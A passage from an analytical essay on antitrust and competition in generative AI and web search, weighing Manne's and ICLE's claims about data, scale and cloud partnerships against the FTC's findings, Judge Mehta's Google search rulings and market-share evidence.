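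ICLE extended the argument from chip factories to AI more broadly at an event in Washington on 21 April 2026, where Manne and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that scale and reinvestment are often signs of competition. A January summary of the white paper warned against policies that "break up scale, cap returns, or second-guess long-term contracts". ICLE (2026) expects such policies to leave fewer companies able to compete at the leading edge. Long-term contracts help a supplier pay for a new factory or data centre because it knows that someone will buy the output, but they can also leave newcomers with only the remaining capacity. An authority would have to look at the contracts to know which effect is larger.

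### What DeepSeek's cheaper training showed

In January 2025 many people thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had made such spending unnecessary. DeepSeek had reported that the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 Nvidia chips for less than two months and saved computing power with methods such as using only a small part of the model to produce each word.

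The $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time. It also left out the cost of buying the chips and hiring the staff. Barnett cites an analysis that puts DeepSeek's total development and infrastructure costs at about $500 million, roughly 90 times as much. He concludes that entry is still very expensive. Such estimates are rough because they depend on how much of a company's equipment one attributes to a single model.

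DeepSeek showed that good engineering can replace a lot of computing power, which fits Manne's view that engineering matters more than what a company owns. It also showed that a developer could get close to the frontier with money from a Chinese hedge fund and no partnership with an American cloud company. That makes $500 million look like an obstacle some newcomers can overcome. But the leaders would not necessarily spend less, because they could adopt the methods DeepSeek published and use the savings to train better models. Anthropic's commitments almost two years later suggest that cheaper training did not reduce the leaders' demand for computing power.

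### Partnerships as a way in

Companies without a hedge fund to finance them can raise money from incumbents. In their July 2024 comments to the US Justice Department, Manne and colleagues discussed three deals. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $18.4 billion, which would be a stake of about 22%, with no board seat. Microsoft had invested $16 million in the French developer Mistral, less than 1% of its value. Microsoft had also hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and paid $620 million for non-exclusive rights to sell access to Inflection's model. Manne and colleagues saw no sign that these deals gave the incumbents control, and had found no reports of exclusivity.

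Manne and colleagues think such deals help competition because incumbents can invest quickly and already own the data centres that a startup needs. Part-ownership can also solve the hold-up problem. If Anthropic adapts its software to Amazon's chips, Amazon could later raise its prices because switching would be expensive for Anthropic. A stake in Anthropic gives Amazon some reason not to, because it would share Anthropic's losses. They add that startups accept these deals willingly, which suggests that incumbents offer something other investors don't. This is good evidence that the deals benefit those startups, but little evidence of how they affect other startups or smaller cloud companies.

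The three deals do not include the largest partnership, between Microsoft and OpenAI. Barnett says Microsoft invested about $13 billion and was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so that arrangement was still in place when Manne and colleagues wrote that they knew of no exclusivity in the three deals they had picked. In March 2025 the British CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control the company. A minority investor can therefore have a lot of influence, especially if it also supplies the computing power.

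Even a completely passive stake changes an investor's incentives. If Amazon owns 22% of Anthropic and takes an Anthropic customer worth $100 in profit, Amazon loses $22 through its stake. It still gains a net $78, so it still has a reason to compete, though a slightly weaker one.

Manne and colleagues also wrote that merger law did not cover Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's founders. The CMA decided in September 2024 that the hiring and the licence together did fall under British merger law, but cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition. The decision contradicts Manne's legal claim, though it supports his economic argument. He and his colleagues still repeated the sentence about merger law unchanged in their November comments to Japan.

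In those comments, Manne and colleagues also respond to the worry that incumbents are cornering the supply of skilled people. They quote a June 2024 article in *The Economist* reporting that all eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Google paper behind modern language models had left the company, and that seven had founded their own. But Google had rehired one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, in August 2024 as part of a deal with his startup Character.AI that Barnett values at more than $2.5 billion, which shows that an incumbent can afford to bring talented people back.

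### The FTC report and Barnett's reply

In 2024 Manne and colleagues relied on press reports, while the FTC's staff could use the agency's legal powers to get information from the companies. In January 2025 the staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue and various rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and some of the deals gave the investor access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and for other startups to get computing power. They did not find that any company had broken the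 law.

According to an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, companies that build applications on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models may design them for the cloud where those models run. Smaller cloud companies that can't offer the models would then lose those customers too. Even CCIA Europe's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), a submission from a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, identified some partnerships as a possible concern, while describing the market as dynamic.

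Barnett replies that most of these deals are not exclusive. Microsoft's exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing became a right of first refusal in January 2025, and Microsoft gave that up too in October. By then OpenAI had signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and Apple was using its chatbot. Microsoft had also invested in competitors of OpenAI, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett thinks Microsoft was hedging, because nobody knew which company or which part of the industry would succeed. He argues that any strategy to deny rivals access to OpenAI's models, if there ever was one, has failed.

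This is a strong reply to the fear that Microsoft would lock up OpenAI for good, but it is weaker as a description of the deals. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and the version of its models that it sells to other developers had to stay on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI can still use other suppliers, but this commitment leaves it much less to spend with them. Anthropic made a similar deal in November 2025, accepting investment from Microsoft and Nvidia and promising to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. It already had Amazon and Google as investors, so it could at least play them off against one another.

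Barnett also concedes that a partnership with a cloud company or similar platform "may have been a predicate condition" for OpenAI's entry, because venture capitalists might not have accepted so much risk. If so, that is a problem for Manne, because OpenAI's success is then weak evidence that anyone with a good idea can enter. It shows only that a newcomer can enter if an incumbent decides to pay for it, and an incumbent is more likely to pay for a company that threatens somebody else's business. Microsoft, for example, had little to lose in search compared with Google. The dependence can fade, though. By Barnett's figures, Microsoft was the only investor in OpenAI's $10 billion round in 2023 but one of 15 in its $6.6 billion round a year later.

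### Manne's warning about intervention

Manne's main policy conclusion is that authorities could reduce competition by trying to protect it. He and Auer had already warned that holding incumbents back might protect OpenAI. Manne and colleagues extended the point to the startups that incumbents fund, writing that OpenAI might "welcome the prospect" of authorities blocking a rival's funding. Barnett adds that if independent developers can't get money from the platforms, the platforms may become the only companies able to build the best models.

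The Justice Department came to share some of this concern. In its search case against Google, it first sought to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 it dropped that demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of future investments. Barnett objects even to advance notice, but it harms a startup far less than losing an investor.

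The warning is most convincing against a ban on investment. It is less convincing against narrower rules, such as those that would stop a cloud company from demanding exclusivity or from passing a startup's technical secrets to its own AI developers. Manne and colleagues say the deals they examined were harmless because they did not require exclusivity or give the investor control. If that is right, a rule against exclusivity would have changed those deals very little.

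## Two tests: the Google search case and the record of entry since 2022

Manne first made his argument about search engines, and a US court has since examined that market in detail. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and others to make its search engine the default on devices and browsers. About half of all US queries went through those defaults. Mehta found that the deals kept rivals from getting enough queries to compete.

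### What the court found about data

In his later ruling on remedies in *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) describes how the feedback loop works at Google. Data on searches and clicks help Google decide which pages to collect, how to rank them, and which advertisements to show. The advertisements bring in money for further improvements. In 2020 Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals together, and 19 times as many on mobile devices.

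Google's data are also broader. An analysis of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing during one week found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. This is a good answer to the argument from diminishing returns. An engineer learns almost nothing from the millionth click on a search for the weather but can learn a lot from the first few clicks on a rare query, and Bing never receives most of the rare queries that Google receives. But the analysis counted each phrase once, no matter how many people typed it, so 93% overstates how often a Bing user types something new to Bing. The analysis also doesn't show how much worse Bing's answers are.

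### How much does click data improve search?

The economists Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker tried to measure this in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), using changes in how long Yahoo and Microsoft kept their search logs. Yahoo, for example, cut the period from 13 months to three and later raised it to 18. Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that shorter periods made results less accurate, which supports Manne. But they tested the value of old data. If a search engine learns mostly from recent clicks, it can delete last year's with little loss of accuracy and still give worse results when it gets fewer clicks each day.

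Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi, in *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), found more support for the loop. They tracked individual queries in Yahoo's records, and the results for a query improved as more people searched for it. The results improved faster when Yahoo also had longer histories of the people searching. A larger search engine usually has more of both kinds of data.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues used a model fitted to more than 2,000 desktop users to estimate how Google's data would affect Bing. They estimated that it would raise Bing's click-through rate (how often users click on its results) from 23.5% to 24.8%. They expected little effect on Bing's market share, as a group of scholars point out in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars to the D.C. Circuit*. This is the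 strongest evidence for Manne's view of search data, although Bing already has many queries, and a newcomer with none might gain much more from Google's data.

The same study is less helpful to Manne on defaults. In the January 2025 version, many users did not change their default back after the researchers switched it from Google to Bing. A third of the Google users they paid to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. Habit and inattention may therefore protect Google more than its data do.

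### Manne's objections to the remedies

The Justice Department and a group of states wanted Mehta to go well beyond banning exclusive deals. Manne (2025), in *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case*, argued that a remedy should fix only the harm the court had found, and that nobody had shown that a rival would have taken much of Google's market without the deals. He relied on evidence from Mozilla's Firefox browser. When Mozilla made Yahoo the default in December 2014, Yahoo's share of Firefox searches rose by about 20 percentage points, but six months later Google's share of the whole market was slightly higher than before. In a 2016 experiment, Bing kept 42% of searches by the twelfth day after becoming the default, and later only 20–35%.

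Those percentages are large compared with the combined share of Google's rivals, which was about 11% of US queries in 2020 (Google had 89.2%). If Bing had been the default wherever Google paid to be, and had kept 20–35% of those searches, it would have gained roughly 10–18% of all US queries. The rivals' combined share would then have at least doubled. This calculation is rough because Firefox users are not typical and an Apple executive testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to preload Bing.

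Manne also had practical objections. Mozilla got about 86% of its funding from search deals with Google, so a ban on payments could have put an end to one of the last browsers not built on Google's code. He thought a court could shorten the deals instead. Chrome, Google's browser, depended on Google's engineers and systems, and a buyer such as Microsoft might use it as Google had. Data sharing would force a judge to decide what Google must hand over, how often and at what price. He cited the Supreme Court's warning in *Trinko* (2004) that such orders can discourage both the leader and its rivals from investing.

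Mehta's decisions in September 2025 were close to what Manne wanted, with one large exception:

| Proposal | Manne, March 2025 | Mehta, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit exclusive or long deals | In favour | Ordered, with a one-year limit on default deals |
| Ban payments for defaults | Against | Refused for now |
| Make Google sell Chrome | Against | Refused |
| Make Google share search data | Against | Ordered, in a narrower form |
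| Restrict or monitor AI investments | Against | Refused even a reporting requirement |

Mehta's reasons on payments were similar to Manne's. He feared that a ban would hurt browser developers and phone makers. On Chrome, he could not find that Google owed enough of its dominance to illegal conduct to justify a forced sale. But he thought that ending exclusivity would not be enough, because most companies would still choose Google for its quality, which came partly from data it had gained through the illegal deals.

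This also answers Manne's complaint that the case was about contracts, not a refusal to share data. US courts try to take away what a company gained by breaking the law, and Mehta counted data among those gains. He did not estimate how much of Google's data came from the deals, and said the law did not require him to. Manne's demand for stronger proof is more persuasive here, because without an estimate nobody can tell whether the order takes away too much or too little.

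### Why Mehta's remedies also cover AI

No witness at the original trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. Mehta found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, but he saw them as possible competitors, and their arrival was one reason for his restraint in choosing remedies.

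It was also a reason for the data order, because chatbots need search. A language model can't know about events after its training, so developers use a technique called grounding, in which the chatbot queries a search engine and uses the results in its answer. Mehta wrote in the full opinion (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that OpenAI had built its own search index because of problems with the quality of other companies' results. Meta used Google's results. Google also sold grounding to other developers, but gave its Gemini chatbot access to parts of its search system that it did not sell.

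The plaintiffs had warned in a May 2025 filing, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, that Google would otherwise use search to stifle competition in generative AI. Mehta accepted part of this concern. He let AI companies benefit from the sharing order and extended the ban on exclusive deals to Gemini. So he thought that newcomers could compete in AI, but he also accepted the leveraging theory that Manne rejects, that Google's search data could help it win there.

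### The briefs and the appeal

ICLE has published two briefs by law-and-economics scholars in the case. Eighteen scholars filed the first, *Law & Economics Scholars Amicus to US District Court*, in May 2025. The second, from 2026, is the appeal brief that cites Allcott. ICLE's web versions don't list the signatories, so they don't show whether Manne signed either brief. The 2025 brief repeats some of his March sentences about Chrome and data almost word for word, so he or his colleagues probably helped to write it.

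In the appeal brief, the scholars argue that people prefer Google. About 35% of searches on Apple devices do not go through Safari's default, yet rivals get only 5.1% of all iPhone searches. Even if all of those came from the 35%, Google would win about 85% of the searches for which it had not bought the default. The plaintiffs' own economist estimated that replacing the defaults in Google's Android agreements with a screen where users choose a search engine would move less than 1% of the US market to rivals. Google already had 80% of searches in 2009, before the period at issue.

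All but the last of these figures depend on the present quality of each search engine. If the deals kept rivals short of data and money for a decade, people would choose Google today partly for that reason, and a choice screen would come too late to help. The 2009 figure is harder to explain this way. The scholars also note that Microsoft refused to invest more in mobile search unless it first got guaranteed distribution. They blame Microsoft for this, but a company would also do this if it believed that quality without users would never be profitable.

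Their last argument is that the court's theory must be wrong because AI companies have succeeded without Google's search data. This doesn't follow, because a company can succeed with a chatbot and still be unable to build a search engine as good as Google's. Several chatbots also depend on search results from Google or Microsoft.

Google's critics think Mehta did too little. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust advocacy group, argues in its *Amicus Brief* (2026), filed on 4 August, that Google's search monopoly is undiminished and that the company is quickly gaining share in generative AI. Mehta had hoped that the large sums flowing into AI would stop Google from outbidding its competitors for defaults. The group calls this speculation, and wants payments for defaults banned and a sale of Chrome reconsidered. It says shared data can improve a rival's product but cannot bring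 it users.

In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*, eight economists, lawyers and technologists suggest a compromise. Google could pay to be the default on no more than half of the devices in each of a partner's product lines. Partners would keep some of Google's money, and rivals could bid to be the default on the other half of the devices. The plan would also produce the evidence that both sides lack, since people would use similar devices with different defaults for years.

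Mehta settled the details of his judgment in an opinion of 5 December 2025, which the U.S. Department of Justice has published. Google says the enforcers' demands for carrying it out go beyond what he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly but reverse the decision letting Google keep paying for default placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states say that unless the court bans these payments, Google can keep buying defaults with money from its illegal deals, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

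Google wants the whole verdict overturned. In a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026), it argues, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

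### Google's access to publishers' content

Google may also have an advantage unrelated to clicks, because websites depend on its search results, as Radsch pointed out. A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects web pages, without losing search traffic, but it can't do the same with Google's main crawler. Jing (2026) argues in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field* that Google therefore gets free content that its AI competitors have to license or do without. Google has let publishers opt out of AI training since 2023, but it did not apply the opt-out to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

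If Jing is right, this is a barrier even under Stigler's narrow definition, because newcomers pay for something that Google gets free. It is a bigger problem for Manne than the data loop, since a newcomer can't remove it by building a better product. Jing's main figure is that honouring every opt-out would have removed about half of Google's training data, based on internal Google reports of 80 billion tokens out of 160 billion. But 160 billion tokens can hardly be everything that Google trains on, since Meta trained Llama 3 on almost a hundred times as many. The advantage is clearest for AI answers inside Google Search, where the opt-out didn't apply.

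Publishers have so far failed to win this argument in court. *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026) describes three lawsuits that Mehta dismissed, one in March by two newspaper publishers and two in September by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. Chegg and Penske said Google traded search traffic for content, but Mehta saw no agreement, because Google never promised them any traffic. Penske also said Google illegally tied AI Overviews to its search engine, but Mehta considered them parts of one product. The newspapers said Google made them supply content if they wanted traffic. Mehta replied that a tying claim normally involves a company forcing customers to buy something, while here Google was the buyer.

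Singh thinks the government could win with a case about Google's power as a buyer. Publishers who want Google to index their pages must also let it use those pages for AI, and she would treat the indexing and the AI use as two separate purchases. The dismissals do not rule out this theory, but no court has accepted it.

### Who has entered generative AI

Newcomers have done much better against Google in AI than in search. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, released Claude in March 2023. Mistral in France, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China, and Elon Musk's xAI all started in 2023. Among the incumbents, Google and Meta released models in early 2023, and Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024.

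At the remedies hearing, an expert witness said that entrants like xAI and DeepSeek, which "may not have existed six months ago", had reached the top ten in model rankings. Both companies were more than a year old, but they had still risen quickly. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Google to offer the best publicly available model. Meta and Amazon are not among those three, despite their user data. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading models.

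Use is much more concentrated than this list of companies suggests. Mehta called generative AI "highly competitive", but he also cited OpenAI's estimate that it had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, against 7% for Gemini and 3% for Claude. Google's estimates of daily queries in March 2025 were lower for ChatGPT, though it still led by a long way:

| Chatbot | Daily queries | Share of these six |
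|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | 71% |
| Meta AI | 200 million | 12% |
| Gemini | 140 million | 8% |
| Grok (xAI) | 75 million | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | 3% |
| Perplexity | 30 million | 2% |

Newcomers handled about 80% of these queries, which is hard to explain if success depends on old stores of user data. But one newcomer handled most of them. US authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' percentage shares, and call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. These six shares give about 5,250.

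Google has grown since then, reporting 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2025 and 650 million in October, when OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. In January 2026 Apple chose Google's models for a new version of Siri. Google's critics see this as leveraging, though Gemini had also become a better product. For now Google's growth probably makes the chatbot market less concentrated, since OpenAI has the most users to lose.

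Business customers have switched more readily. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI had received half in 2023. A leader can therefore lose its position within two years, at least among customers who compare models carefully. But these three companies still received 88% of the spending, which is closer to the small group of leaders that Vipra and Korinek predicted than to a monopoly.

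Prices have fallen quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $1.25 for the much better GPT-5 in August 2025. Competition probably explains part of this, but better chips and cheaper methods would have led even a monopolist to cut its prices somewhat. Newer models also often use more tokens per answer, so a customer's bill falls less than the price per token does.

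### Entry, survival and profit

Manne's argument about data requires only that new companies can enter the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have shown that companies without much user data can build products that people prefer to Google's and Meta's, so such data is not essential for entry. However, the six newcomers that released models in 2022 and 2023 or shortly afterwards were all founded by 2023, before the leaders had hundreds of millions of users and spent tens of billions of dollars a year. Investors will still fund new entrants, at least when the founders are famous. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI leaders founded in 2024 and 2025, each raised at least $2 billion within about a year.

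His broader claim that authorities have little reason to intervene also depends on some newcomers surviving near the frontier, or on new ones continuing to replace them. Otherwise, the leaders could raise prices once their early competitors were gone. Anthropic and OpenAI have survived, with a lot of money from incumbents, while Inflection lost most of its founders to Microsoft.

Manne's argument can hold even if newcomers lose money today, because investors will fund losses if they expect profits later. Anthropic's recent operating loss does not suggest that it is protected from competition. But companies may also accept such losses because they hope to have little competition later. It would be evidence against Manne if the leaders earned high profits for years and no new company joined them.
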